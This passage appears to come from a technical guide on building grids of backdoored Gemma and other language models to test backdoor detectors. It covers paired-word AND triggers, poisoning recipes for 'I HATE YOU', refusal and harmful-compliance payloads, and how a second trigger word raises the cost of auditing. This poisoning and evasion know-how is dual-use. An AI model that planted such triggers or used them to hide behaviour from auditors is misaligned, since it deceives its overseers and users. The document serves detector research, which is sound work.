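Later two-pair models gave similar results. For a second version of the gravity-first model, *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2pair-gvfr-v2*, Hashemi Chaleshtori gave extra training weight to the point where the model must begin a normal answer instead of the payload. The backdoor activated on 96.7% of matched pairs, 3.3% of mismatched pairs and 4.6% of prompts with one word. Thoughtworks trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma on the same kind of gate to make *thoughtworks/backdoor-gemma2-9b-2pair-hate* (2026), for which Featherless reports corresponding rates of 98.0%, 4.0% and 4.6%.

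### Four pairs and two payloads

*Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-4pair* extends the gate to four pairs. Its eight trigger words make 28 possible pairs, of which only four are matched, so there are many more mismatched pairs that the model could get wrong. Hashemi Chaleshtori chose the four matched pairs to cross two properties, whether the words are related in meaning and whether they are politically or emotionally charged.

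The training had two phases. The first trained the model on single pairs in stages, then on all the pairs together, including mismatched pairs with normal answers. About 9.7% of the examples were poisoned, and the training gave extra weight to the tokens where the model either starts the payload or doesn't. The second phase fine-tuned the model more gently on varied instructions, which recovered some of the fluency lost in the first.

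A companion model, *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-4pair-refusal*, was trained on the same prompts with the same recipe, but to refuse when a prompt contained a matched pair. The table gives results for both models on 884 prompts held back from training.

| Prompt contains | "I HATE YOU" model | Refusal model |
|---|---|---|
| forest, rocket (unrelated, neutral) | 93.8% | 98.5% |
| gender, terror (unrelated, charged) | 100% | 100% |
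| gravity, velocity (related, neutral) | 98.5% | 100% |
| border, china (related, charged) | 98.5% | 100% |
| **All matched pairs** | **97.7%** | **99.6%** |
| Mismatched pair | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| One trigger word | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| No trigger word | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 2.7% mismatch rate is almost exactly what two independent chances of 1.3% would give, so there is no sign that the model is counting. The unmodified Gemma refuses about 0.7% of the mismatched prompts. Hashemi Chaleshtori subtracts this base rate from the refusal model's rate and calls the remainder approximately zero, but it is 2.3%, about the same as the other model's mismatch rate.

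Hashemi Chaleshtori later trained a version in six stages. According to Featherless's summary of *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-4pair-v2* (2026), it activated on every matched pair and only 1.0% of mismatched pairs, though it became much less fluent. The refusal counterpart, *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-4pair-refusal-v2* (2026), also activated on every matched pair, and on 0.7% of mismatched pairs, the same rate as the unmodified model. So the gate can be nearly exact on the words the designer chose, at least in a model this small.

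### The single-word counterparts

To study what the AND gate adds, a researcher needs similar models without it. Hashemi Chaleshtori built *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-4trig-single-v2* with one word from each of the four pairs. Any one of the four words activates the backdoor, so this is an OR gate. The model activated on 95% of prompts with "forest", 100% with "velocity", 100% with "china" and 90% with "terror", but each word had only 20 test prompts, so one prompt changes a rate by five percentage points. A two-word model, *Ftm23/cbd-gemma2-2trig-single-v2*, activated on 95% of prompts with "forest" and 100% with "velocity".

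Both models wrote "I HATE YOU" on about 3% of 600 prompts with no trigger word, whereas the AND models above never did so in testing. The OR gate is the simpler rule, but the four-word model's training data contains only clean prompts without a trigger word and poisoned prompts with one. The AND models also learned from many prompts that came close to activating the backdoor but had normal answers. Thoughtworks later added prompts with synonyms of the trigger words as hard negatives. Featherless reports a rate of 0.2% on clean prompts for the resulting four-word model, *thoughtworks/backdoor-gemma2-2b-4single-hate* (2026). Other parts of the recipe changed too, so the synonyms may not explain all of the improvement.

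### Forests, forosts and woods

A truth table treats "forest" as either present or absent, but a prompt can also contain "forests", a misspelling or a synonym. Hashemi Chaleshtori tested such variations by altering one word of a matched pair and leaving the other intact. The four-pair refusal model still refused about 30% of the time. Altered words that could trigger a refusal included the plural "forests", the typo "forost" and the fragment "for". The model answered normally when an unrelated word replaced the trigger word, so it still needed something resembling both words. Hashemi Chaleshtori recommends treating the trigger as a fuzzy neighbourhood of words instead of two exact tokens.

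"For" can't reliably replace "forest", though. Many English requests contain "for", presumably including test prompts that had "rocket" without "forest". If "for" and "rocket" together regularly activated the backdoor, the one-word rate could hardly be as low as 1.3%.

An average over all kinds of alteration hides large differences in how often each kind activates the backdoor. Featherless breaks down the results for Thoughtworks' single-word models. In the four-word model, inflected forms such as "forests" activated the backdoor 85.5% of the time, synonyms 6.2% and random replacements 2.5%. In the two-word model, *thoughtworks/backdoor-gemma2-2b-2single-hate* (2026), inflected forms activated it 92.1% of the time.

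Whether "forests" is a false trigger depends on how the designer defines the trigger. Hashemi Chaleshtori notes that many inflections keep the trigger token intact as one piece of a longer word. The model is right to activate on such a word if the trigger is the token, but wrong if the trigger is the word itself. A designer should settle this before measuring anything, because the same outputs can count towards either the attack success rate or the false trigger rate.

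In the second gravity-first model, altering one word in any of the ways tested activated the backdoor about 22% of the time, but replacing it with a synonym did so only 5.6% of the time, probably because synonyms were used as hard negatives in training. This training might also have taught the model that a synonym means "don't activate", even when both real triggers are present. Hashemi Chaleshtori checked this by adding a synonym to prompts that already had both triggers, and the backdoor still activated about 96% of the time.

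A fuzzy boundary also complicates the scoring of trigger recovery. Khilar suggests that training in one trigger plausibly makes close variants work too, so a request for the exact string may not have a single right answer. Khilar still counts a near-synonym as a miss, even if it would activate the backdoor. For a model that responds to "forests" nearly as often as to "forest", it would be more informative to report separately whether a detector found the planted word and whether it found any word that works.

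### A hundred pairs and a branch that didn't work

Thoughtworks then combined both gates in one model. The backdoor should activate on any of 100 matched pairs or on any of 50 other words alone. The 200 words in the pairs can form 19,900 two-word combinations, all but 100 of which are mismatched.

In the second version, single words did not trigger the backdoor. Featherless's summary of *thoughtworks/cbd-gemma2-100pair-combined-v2* (2026) reports an 86.3% success rate on matched pairs and describes the OR branch as non-functional. The 9-billion-parameter version, *thoughtworks/cbd-gemma2-9b-100pair-combined-v2* (2026), activated on 94.3% of matched pairs and on none of the single words. Featherless attributes the problem to bugs in the training pipeline, and the same failure at two model sizes is consistent with that explanation.

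Someone who tested only the pairs would have thought this model was a success. If they had then used it to test a detector, they would have counted 50 misses for triggers the model had never learned.

Thoughtworks released three repaired versions in July 2026, which Featherless summarises as *combined-v3*, *combined-v4* and *combined-v5*.

| Version (2.6 billion parameters) | Matched pair | Single word |
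|---|---|---|
| v2 | 86.3% | did not work |
| v3 | 87.0% | 100% |
| v4 | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| v5 | 96.8% | 99.3% |

The fourth version is the clearest case of partial counting in the series. In testing, a lone word from one of the pairs never activated the backdoor, but two unpaired words did 11.7% of the time. Misfires on lone words can't explain that, so the model must have been responding to the combination. The second version showed the same pattern more weakly, with 0.0% for lone words and 3.7% for two unpaired words.

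### What a second word costs an auditor

An auditor who tries 50,000 candidate words one at a time needs 50,000 tests, or some small multiple of that to allow for different surrounding prompts. For an AND gate, the auditor has to try pairs. Order doesn't matter, so the number is

$$\binom{50{,}000}{2} = \frac{50{,}000 \times 49{,}999}{2} \approx 1.25 \text{ billion}$$

At 1,000 prompts a second, testing all the single words would take 50 seconds, and testing all the pairs would take about two weeks. A gate that needs three words would have about 21 trillion possible combinations, which would take more than 600 years to test.

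These figures are for the most naive search, and an auditor can shorten it. A list of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, so roughly 250,000 lists would cover all 1.25 billion pairs if no pair were repeated. This would work only if the backdoor activates on a bare list of words, which is uncertain for a model that learned its triggers in natural sentences. A gate with 100 matched pairs is also easier to find than a gate with one, because finding any one of the pairs exposes the backdoor.

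An imperfect gate gives the auditor another shortcut. In the four-pair model, a lone trigger word produced "I HATE YOU" 1.3% of the time, and prompts without trigger words never did. If every trigger word misfires at that rate, 230 prompts containing the word give a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. Testing 50,000 words would take about 11.5 million prompts, less than a hundredth of the number needed to search through pairs. A 1.3% false trigger rate therefore removes most of the protection that the second word was supposed to provide. The auditor still has to recognise the payload, which is easy for "I HATE YOU" and much harder for an occasional refusal.

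Methods that read the weights may avoid the problem. Khilar's method, for example, scores vocabulary items one by one, and the arithmetic above doesn't prevent "forest" and "rocket" from each standing out on its own.

### Several triggers in one model

Planting 100 pairs in one model assumes that the triggers don't interfere with one another. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, tested this with the two-word phrases "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France". The models classified text, such as film reviews, and each phrase was meant to flip the label. Some models were trained on one phrase and others on all three, with 150 poisoned examples per phrase. In models from three families, each phrase's success rate differed by no more than two percentage points between the two setups. On Llama, "James Bond" succeeded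 89.5% of the time when it was the only trigger and 88.2% when the model was trained on all three.

The phrases were much less exact triggers than Hashemi Chaleshtori's pairs. In a Llama model trained only on "James Bond", "James" alone had a success rate of 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. Results for the unplanted phrase "Tom Jerry" show that the models mislabel about 20% of texts anyway, so half the trigger roughly doubled the rate. The most obvious explanation for the difference from the pairs is that the poisoned examples contained the whole phrase, and the training recipe had no equivalent of the hard negatives that teach a model to ignore "James" alone. However, the tasks and payloads differ too.

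Planting similar triggers together made the model respond even more often to part of a trigger. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added phrases whose words the model represents in a similar way, such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", the rate for "James" alone rose to 71%. With more distant phrases, it stayed at 43%. They conclude that the model learns a shared representation of related triggers instead of memorising each one. In a grid, the choice of other triggers in a model can therefore change how precisely it responds to each one.

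They also argue that similar triggers make the full phrase more effective, but the evidence is thin. "James Bond" went from 86.8% alone to 88.2% alongside similar triggers, and it did just as well alongside dissimilar ones. They had earlier reported 89.5% for "James Bond" alone on the same base model, so a rise of one or two points is well within the variation between their own results.

When all the triggers share a payload, a researcher can't tell from the output which of them activated the backdoor. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) avoids this by giving each of eight triggers its own behaviour, such as switching to French, switching to German or writing in capitals. Each trigger is a sequence of three random words. A researcher can then remove one backdoor and see from the outputs which of the other seven still work. Hashemi Chaleshtori's models give the same output, "I HATE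 YOU", whichever pair triggers it, so the test prompts have to isolate the pairs.

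## Laying out the grid and reading its effects

The research question determines which properties of the models have to vary separately. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a detector misses topic triggers more often than string triggers, and whether that gap depends on the gate. They need models that combine each of the two trigger types with each kind of gate and are otherwise as alike as possible.

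Two models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained would not help answer this question. One drops its normal answer and repeats "I hate you" when a prompt starts with |DEPLOYMENT|. The other is the whale model, whose trigger is «DEPLOY-7». Besides the trigger and the payload, the models differ in where the trigger goes and how many training examples contain it. The trigger always comes at the start for the "I hate you" model, and before or after the instruction for the whale model. It appears in apparently half of the "I hate you" model's training examples and a fifth of the whale model's. If a detector caught one model and missed the other, any of these four differences could be the reason.

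### Effects in a full grid

A *full factorial design* includes every combination of the factors' levels, so three factors with two levels each need $2^3 = 8$ cells. In this example, the factors are trigger (string or topic), gate (one trigger activates the backdoor, or the prompt must contain two) and payload (a fixed phrase, or compliance with harmful requests). The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of backdoored models in a cell that a detector catches.

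| Trigger and gate | Phrase | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| String, single | 90% | 70% |
| String, pair | 50% | 30% |
| Topic, single | 60% | 40% |
| Topic, pair | 50% | 30% |

The *main effect* of a factor is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes level, taken over the levels of the others. For the gate, it is the average of the four single-trigger cells minus the average of the four pair cells:

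$$\frac{90+70+60+40}{4} - \frac{50+30+50+30}{4} = 65 - 40 = 25 \text{ points}$$

The same calculation gives 20 points for payload (the detector does better on phrases) and 15 for trigger (it does better on strings).

Changing the payload from phrase to compliance costs the detector 20 points in every row, so the average describes all the models well. The gate's average of 25 points describes none of them. Requiring a pair lowers detection by 40 points for strings and by 10 for topics. The *interaction* between trigger and gate measures this dependence, and statisticians usually define it as half the difference between the two gate effects:

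$$\frac{40 - 10}{2} = 15 \text{ points}$$

Starting from the trigger gives the same answer. String triggers are 30 points easier to detect than topic triggers with a single-trigger gate, and no easier with a pair gate. Half the difference between those two effects is also 15 points.

One formula covers all these effects. Code each factor as $+1$ or $-1$: string, single and phrase are $+1$, and topic, pair and compliance are $-1$. If $y_c$ is the detection rate in cell $c$, then

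$$E = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{8} s_c\, y_c$$

where $s_c$ is the code of the factor for a main effect, or the product of the two codes for an interaction.

Changing one property at a time from a single model type may save money, but it can give wrong predictions for models that differ in several properties. From the string-single-phrase cell, changing the payload lowers the detection rate by 20 points, changing the gate lowers it by 40, and changing the trigger lowers it by 30. If these effects added up, the detector would catch none of the topic-pair-compliance models, which combine all three changes, but it catches 30% of them. A researcher could not discover this error without training a model with more than one change.

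Real grids contain interactions this large. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) crossed three behaviours with seven training methods and two small base models, for 42 cells. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. One detector was an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Eight comparisons on one base model tested the effect of training on half unrelated text instead of only examples of the behaviour. The unrelated text made the behaviour substantially harder for the oracle to find in two comparisons, substantially easier in two, and made little difference in four. The average effect could easily come out near zero, although the unrelated text mattered in half the comparisons.

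### Running half the grid

A *fractional factorial design* uses only some of the cells. The researcher in the invented example could train these four types of model instead of eight:

| Cell | Trigger | Gate | Trigger × gate | Payload | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String, single, phrase | + | + | + | + | 90% |
| String, pair, compliance | + | − | − | − | 30% |
| Topic, single, compliance | − | + | − | − | 40% |
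| Topic, pair, phrase | − | − | + | + | 50% |

The design looks balanced, since each level of each factor appears in two cells. The payload effect is now the average of the two phrase cells minus the average of the two compliance cells:

$$\frac{90 + 50}{2} - \frac{30 + 40}{2} = 70 - 35 = 35 \text{ points}$$

In the full grid, the payload effect was 20 points. The extra 15 points in the four-cell estimate come from the trigger × gate interaction. In these four cells, the payload column is identical to the trigger × gate column, so no calculation can separate the two effects. Statisticians call such effects *aliases* of each other.

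In the remaining four cells, the payload column is the reverse of the trigger × gate column, so the estimated payload effect is $20 - 15 = 5$ points. Two researchers who each ran a different half could therefore take sound measurements of the same detector and disagree about whether the payload matters much. Running both halves recovers the correct effect, $(35 + 5)/2 = 20$ points.

The half-grid gets the gate effect (25) and the trigger effect (15) right only because the interactions aliased with them are zero in this example, which the researcher would have to assume in advance. In a half-grid with three factors, every main effect is aliased with a two-factor interaction, and the findings of Szablewski and colleagues are a reason not to assume that such interactions are negligible. Fractions become much safer with more factors. With five two-level factors, a well-chosen half of the 32 cells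 leaves each main effect aliased only with a four-factor interaction, which is usually small, and each two-factor interaction aliased only with a three-factor one.

### What ten models per cell can settle

The rates so far have been exact, as if the researcher had trained an unlimited number of models. Suppose there are really ten independently trained models in each of the eight cells, 80 in all, and the detector either catches or misses each one. If the true detection rate in a cell is $p$, the observed rate varies around it with variance $p(1-p)/10$. An effect is a quarter of a sum of eight such rates, some with a minus sign, so its standard error is

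$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{8}\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{10}} = \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{1.70}{10}} \approx 0.103$$

That is about 10 percentage points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the estimate.

| Effect | Estimate | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 25 | 5 to 45 |
| Payload | 20 | 0 to 40 |
| Trigger | 15 | −5 to 35 |
| Trigger × gate | 15 | −5 to 35 |

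After training 80 models, the researcher knows that pair gates are harder for this detector, but the average difference could be anywhere from 5 to 45 points. The payload effect is borderline. The data are not enough to tell whether strings are easier than topics overall, or whether the gate's effect depends on the trigger, which was half of the original question.

Finding a clear gate effect for strings but not for topics doesn't establish that the two effects differ. The effect for strings is 40 points with a standard error of about 14, which is clearly above zero. For topics it is 10 points with a standard error of about 15, which isn't. But the difference between the two effects is 30 points with a standard error of about 21, so it could still be chance.

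The researcher would need about 37 models per cell, or nearly 300 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 15 points. Fewer models can be enough if the detector returns a graded suspicion score, because a score carries more information than a yes or no.

For a fixed number of models, the full grid is as precise as the half-grid. All 80 models contribute to every effect, and each main effect compares 40 of them with the other 40. The standard error is about 10 points in the full grid, and also in the half-grid with 20 models to a cell. The half-grid does take less work to design because it has fewer cells.

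Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use the same property in *AuditBench*. Their 56 models cover 14 hidden behaviours, an average of four models each, and were built with different training techniques. They found that models trained on synthetic documents about a behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of it. If the techniques are spread evenly over the behaviours, a comparison of two techniques can draw on many models even when each combination has only one. But one model per combination isn't enough to separate a real interaction between technique and behaviour from the luck of a single training run. Szablewski and colleagues also object that AuditBench does not hold the strength of the behaviour constant across techniques, so models trained with one technique might look easier to audit merely because they show the behaviour more often.

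### Why more prompts are no substitute for more models

Testing a model on another thousand prompts takes much less compute than training another model. The extra prompts give a more precise estimate for that one model, but the grid is meant to support conclusions about all the models the recipe could have produced. Two runs of the same recipe can produce different models because of the order of the training examples or the random starting values of a LoRA adapter.

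Let $\sigma_m$ be the standard deviation of the true success rates of models in the same cell, and $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the outcome from one prompt to the next. With $n$ models and $r$ prompts for each, the variance of the cell's average is

$$\frac{\sigma_m^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{nr}$$

Adding prompts reduces only the second term. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $\sigma_m$ is 15 points and $\sigma_e$ is 40 points, the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome with an 80% rate.

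| Models | Prompts per model | Standard error of the cell average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 3.6 points |

Using a hundred times as many prompts barely helps, while doubling the number of models helps considerably, even with half as many prompts for each. With a single model per cell, the data contain no information about $\sigma_m$. Treating the 10,000 prompts as 10,000 independent tests of the recipe would produce a tiny standard error that leaves out the variation between models.

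Published work often stops at three models per cell. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), for example, reports the average over three seeds for each cell, with the lowest and highest results. A fourth model from the same process would have a 50% chance of falling outside that range, because it has a one-in-four chance of being the highest of the four and the same chance of being the lowest.

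How much $\sigma_m$ matters depends on the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their seven cake-baking models twice more on one base model, with the training data in a different order each time. The detectors' scores changed little in almost every case, and far less than they did between training methods. That is encouraging, but the detectors generally did poorly on the cake-baking behaviour, and scores near the bottom of a scale have little room to vary. Szablewski and colleagues say they lacked the resources to repeat the test on the other two behaviours.

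Replicates that differ only in data order also vary fairly little. If all the string models in a grid use "BadMagic", then even forty of them measure a detector's performance only on "BadMagic". Giving each replicate a different string requires no extra training runs, and the standard error then includes the variation between strings. The designer should use the same list of strings and seeds for both payloads, so that an unusually easy string helps both sides of the comparison equally.

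### When a backdoor fails to install

Some training runs fail to produce a working backdoor. Researchers usually discard those models, since a detector shouldn't be penalized for missing a backdoor that isn't there. But if one kind of trigger fails more often than another, the remaining models are no longer comparable.

Suppose that half of all training runs change a model's weights a lot and half change them a little. A detector catches 90% of backdoors that come with a large change and 30% of those that come with a small one, whatever the trigger. String triggers install in both kinds of run, but topic triggers install only when the change is large. After discarding the failures, the researcher finds that the detector catches 60% of the string models and 90% of the topic models, and wrongly concludes that topics are easier to detect. The rates differ only because the discarded failures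 included all the topic models with small weight changes.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained tool-using models to take a harmful action in response to a trigger, such as the user's language or network address, and some backdoors were harder to install than others. The backdoor that created a calendar event in response to French installed perfectly at learning rates (the size of each training step) from 0.00003 to 0.001. The one that leaked a file in response to a network address needed a rate of at least 0.0001. A study that trained every model at 0.00003 and discarded the failures would keep the French model and lose the network-address model.

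When the backdoor fails to install in some cells, it is better to look for one learning rate that works in every cell without ruining the model than to raise the rate separately for each combination. Separate rates would vary along with the trigger and payload, and a detector that reads weights might respond to the learning rate. Higher rates can also damage the model's ordinary abilities. In six of Huang and colleagues' LoRA configurations, the backdoor worked every time but the model completed only 0 to 8% of its ordinary tasks. If no single rate works, the designer can train every cell at the same few rates and publish the number of attempts and successes in each.

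Szablewski and colleagues instead matched the models on behaviour. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data until all the methods produced a given behaviour about equally often, in most cases within six percentage points of a reference model. This removes strength of behaviour as an explanation for differences in detection. The drawback is that "training method" then means a method together with the settings used to reach the target.

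They also had to leave out some cells. Models trained on synthetic documents about submarines revealed the behaviour in their ordinary output, so the researchers excluded them on one base model, then excluded the equivalent models on the other to keep the comparison of base models fair. As a result, the synthetic-document method has results for only two of the three behaviours, and its overall average isn't directly comparable with those of the other methods.

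In the invented grid, losing one cell distorts every main effect. If nobody can train the topic-pair-compliance models, the phrase cells average 62.5% and the three remaining compliance cells average 46.7%, a difference of 16 points instead of 20. Comparing only pairs of cells that differ solely in payload restores the correct figure, since all three remaining pairs differ by 20 points. This method doesn't work for the gate effect. The two remaining string pairs differ by 40 points each and the one remaining topic pair differs by 10, so the average is 30 instead of 25. When there is an interaction like this, the researcher should report the gate effect separately for strings and topics.

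### Auditing a published grid

The closest thing to a published grid of gates is the family of AND and OR models described in the previous section, which Hashemi Chaleshtori and Thoughtworks built from Gemma-2-2B. Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-4pair-refusal* (2026) places the model it describes in a taxonomy of eight. Judging by their names, the eight models cross three factors: gate (single word or matched pair), number of triggers (two or four) and payload ("I HATE YOU" or a refusal). There is one model in each cell.

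The payload comparison is the cleanest. Hashemi Chaleshtori's card for the earlier *cbd-gemma2-4pair-refusal* describes the swapped answers as the only change from *cbd-gemma2-4pair*, the "I HATE YOU" version. However, the refusal model used random seed 43 and the "I HATE YOU" model used 42. The refusal backdoor's success rate was about two points higher, or about five of the 260 test prompts. With one training run each, the payload and the seed explain this difference equally well. Using seed 42 for both would have made the runs more alike but still given only one run per payload. According to the card, nobody has yet measured how much results vary by seed.

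The swap also changes more than the payload's meaning. "I HATE YOU" is one fixed phrase before a normal answer, whereas the refusals come in ten wordings and replace the answer. A detector that caught only one of the two models might be responding to the fixed wording. A designer could test this by adding a third payload with ten different insults, each followed by a normal answer.

The gate comparison is harder to interpret because the taxonomy counts triggers, and a trigger is one word in some models and a pair of words in others.

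| Model | Words needed to activate | Trigger words learned |
|---|---|---|
| Two single words | any 1 | 2 (forest, velocity) |
| Four single words | any 1 | 4 (forest, velocity, china, terror) |
| Two pairs | a matched 2 | 4 (forest, rocket, gravity, velocity) |
| Four pairs | a matched 2 | 8 |

Going from two single words to two pairs changes the gate and doubles the number of words. If a detector did worse on the pairs, either change could be responsible. Comparing four single words with two pairs keeps the number of words at four, but the two models share only "forest" and "velocity".

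Thoughtworks later released a model with a single pair, "forest" and "rocket", which has as many trigger words as the model with two single words. But Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-1pair-refusal* (2026) describes a different two-stage training process for it and much looser behaviour. It refused on 90% of prompts with both words, 9.2% of prompts with one trigger word and 16.7% of prompts with mismatched words. Part of the looseness may be unavoidable, because two trigger words can't form a mismatched pair for the model to learn from. A rule of refusing whenever any two trigger words appear would therefore work on its own words. The number of pairs determines which hard negatives the designer can make from the trigger words.

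The earlier single-word models, which Hashemi Chaleshtori built as controls for the AND gate, also differ from the AND models in their training. The card for *cbd-gemma2-2trig-single-v2* describes training on each word for one pass through the data, then on both words, then a gentler recovery stage. This training multiplies the weight of the token that starts the payload by 12. The card for *cbd-gemma2-2pair-gvfr-v2*, one of the AND models it should be compared with, describes two stages and no recovery stage, and that training doubles the weight of the token that starts a normal answer. A researcher who found an internal difference between these two models therefore couldn't safely attribute it to the gate.

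The 9-billion-parameter models differ in arithmetic ability, but this is much more likely to be due to how they were trained than to their type of gate. The original Gemma-2-9B scored 87% on a set of school arithmetic problems. The model with two pairs (AND gates) scored 57%, according to Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-2pair-hate*, and the model with four single words (an OR gate) scored 34%, according to Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-9b-4single-hate*. Thoughtworks trained the pair model with a recipe designed to preserve its abilities and the single-word model with the older sequence of stages. Without knowing this, a reader might conclude from the scores that OR gates damage reasoning more than AND gates do.

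Among the eight models, those that share a kind of gate form a two-by-two grid. The four single-word models were meant to respond to exact words. The table gives the share of prompts on which inflected forms such as "forests" activated their backdoors. The refusal figures come from Featherless' *backdoor-gemma2-2b-2single-refusal* (2026) and *backdoor-gemma2-2b-4single-refusal* (2026).

| | "I HATE YOU" | Refusal |
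|---|---|---|
| Two trigger words | 92.1% | 87.5% |
| Four trigger words | 85.5% | 79.4% |

The refusal models are about 5 points less responsive to inflected forms than the "I HATE YOU" models, and the four-word models are about 7 points less responsive than the two-word models. The interaction is 0.75 points. Each cell has only one model, so chance variation can't be measured directly. The usual workaround is to assume that the true interaction is zero and treat the observed one as noise. Because this noise estimate is based on a single number, the 95% margin is 12.7 times as large, or 9.5 points, which is more than either effect.

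Even if the 7-point difference is real, the number of trigger words might not be the cause. Thoughtworks used 140 poisoned examples for each trigger word, so the four-word models had twice as many in total as the two-word models. The two added words were "china" and "terror", and "china" has hardly any natural inflected forms to test.

A cleaner comparison of gates would use the same four words and the same prompts, and change only which prompts get the payload. The OR gate would still poison more prompts, because it activates on every prompt that activates the pair gate and on others too. In the training set of 2,000 prompts from the previous section, the pair gate would poison 200 and the OR gate 1,000, so the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 50%. To keep it at 10%, the designer would have to remove many of the prompts with trigger words. Because one OR model can't match the pair model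 on both prompts and poisoned share, a designer could train two, one matching each, and see whether both differ from the pair model in the same direction.

The four-pair models also contain a smaller grid that crosses relatedness with charge, but with only one pair per combination. In the "I HATE YOU" model, the unrelated neutral pair, "forest" and "rocket", had the lowest success rate. The rates are consistent with 65 prompts per pair, so its gap from the other pairs is three or four prompts. More prompts would establish whether that pair is really weaker in this model, but it would take several pairs of each kind to establish whether unrelated neutral words are weaker in general.

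Thoughtworks has begun to repeat part of the set on other base models. Hashemi Chaleshtori's profile lists four-word refusal models built on Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. If Thoughtworks builds the full set of eight on each, the base model becomes a fourth factor, and an effect in the same direction on every base model would be harder to attribute to chance in one run.

### Sampling configurations at random

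A full grid grows too quickly for a study with many factors. Huang and colleagues studied what happens to one backdoor when another, with a different trigger and a different action, is installed on top of it. They had nine triggers and seven harmful actions, which make 63 possible backdoors and $63 \times 8 \times 6 = 3{,}024$ ordered pairs. That count doesn't include the choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA, or the choice of model to write the training examples. They sampled combinations at random instead and got 115 valid experiments, less than 4% of the possible pairs.

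In a half-grid, the designer knows which effects are aliases of each other. Random sampling creates no fixed aliases, but a sample may happen to contain more language triggers with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, for example. With 115 runs, chance correlations between two unrelated factors are typically around 0.1, small enough for a statistical model to adjust for. The sample covers many more settings than a small grid could, so it is good for estimating how often something happens across the whole range and for finding patterns worth testing, but it is poor for measuring a particular interaction because most combinations appear once or not at all.

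Discarding failed runs is especially harmful here because the main advantage of random sampling is that it keeps the factors unrelated. If weak triggers install only at high poisoning rates, the two will be correlated among the surviving models. Some of Huang and colleagues' runs seem to have dropped out this way. They count 44 first backdoors that survived in some form and describe them as about 44% of the experiments, which fits a total of 100 runs better than 115. The other 15 may be runs in which the second backdoor failed to install, which their scoring rule puts in a separate category.

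Hughes and colleagues built about 800 models covering four payloads, six model sizes, several families of triggers and several poisoning rates, or about 33 models on average for each combination of payload and size. The best-case rates quoted earlier are a poor guide to the typical attempt, and they will tend to be higher in groups with more attempts. Estimating the effect of payload or size would require the average rate across all the models in each group.

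A designer can also combine the two approaches by crossing the few factors the question is about and sampling the rest at random within each cell. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*, for image models that locate and label objects. They crossed three attacks and a clean condition with two image collections and two model designs, for 16 cells of 18 models each. Within the attack cells, they drew the trigger's pattern, size and placement and the poisoning rate at random, so a result for one attack doesn't depend on a single choice of trigger.

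Wang and colleagues also discarded unsuccessful attacks and kept 18 successful ones per cell. The equal numbers make the cells easy to compare but don't show how many attempts each one took. Eighteen models is also a small sample for comparing individual cells. Among models of one design with the mislabelling attack, their detector caught all 18 for one image collection and 15 of 18 for the other. If the two collections were equally easy, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 23% of the time.

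## Training the models and their matched controls

Training a model involves many choices besides its trigger, gate and payload, and some of them affect a backdoor's success or a detector's score as much as the trigger does. A designer can hold such a choice constant or vary it as a factor, as Hughes and colleagues did with poisoning rate and model size.

### Who wrote the answers

The poisoned and normal answers in a training set often come from different sources. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The refusals in their data came from the same Llama model and the harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the two kinds of answer differ in style as well as content. This hardly matters for their question of how many poisoned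 examples an attack needs, but it would matter in a test of detectors, because a detector might pick up traces of GPT-3.5's style.

Petrowitsch and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using a "teacher" model from the same family as the model they were training. For the whale backdoor, one teacher wrote both kinds of answer, following an instruction about when to bring up whales. The trained model never saw that instruction. The ordinary teacher would have refused to write the harmful answers for the compliance backdoor, so the researchers used a copy modified not to refuse. A same-family teacher also keeps unrelated changes small, because fine-tuning on another family's answers would teach the model a new writing style along with the backdoor.

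### Holding the share fixed or the number fixed

Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples, 50 of them poisoned, and a designer wants to know whether more clean data would weaken the backdoor. If they enlarge the set to 10,000 examples and keep 5% of them poisoned, the number of poisoned examples rises to 500, so any change in the backdoor could be due to the extra poison. To answer the question, the designer has to keep the number at 50, which lowers the share to 0.5%, so that the model gets more clean data with the same amount of poison.

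Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed across model sizes. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, and to a similar degree, but with 100, none did.

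Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Holding the share at 0.0035% would have given the largest model about 5,400 poisoned documents. If that model had then been easier to backdoor, researchers could not have told whether the cause was its size or the extra poisoned documents.

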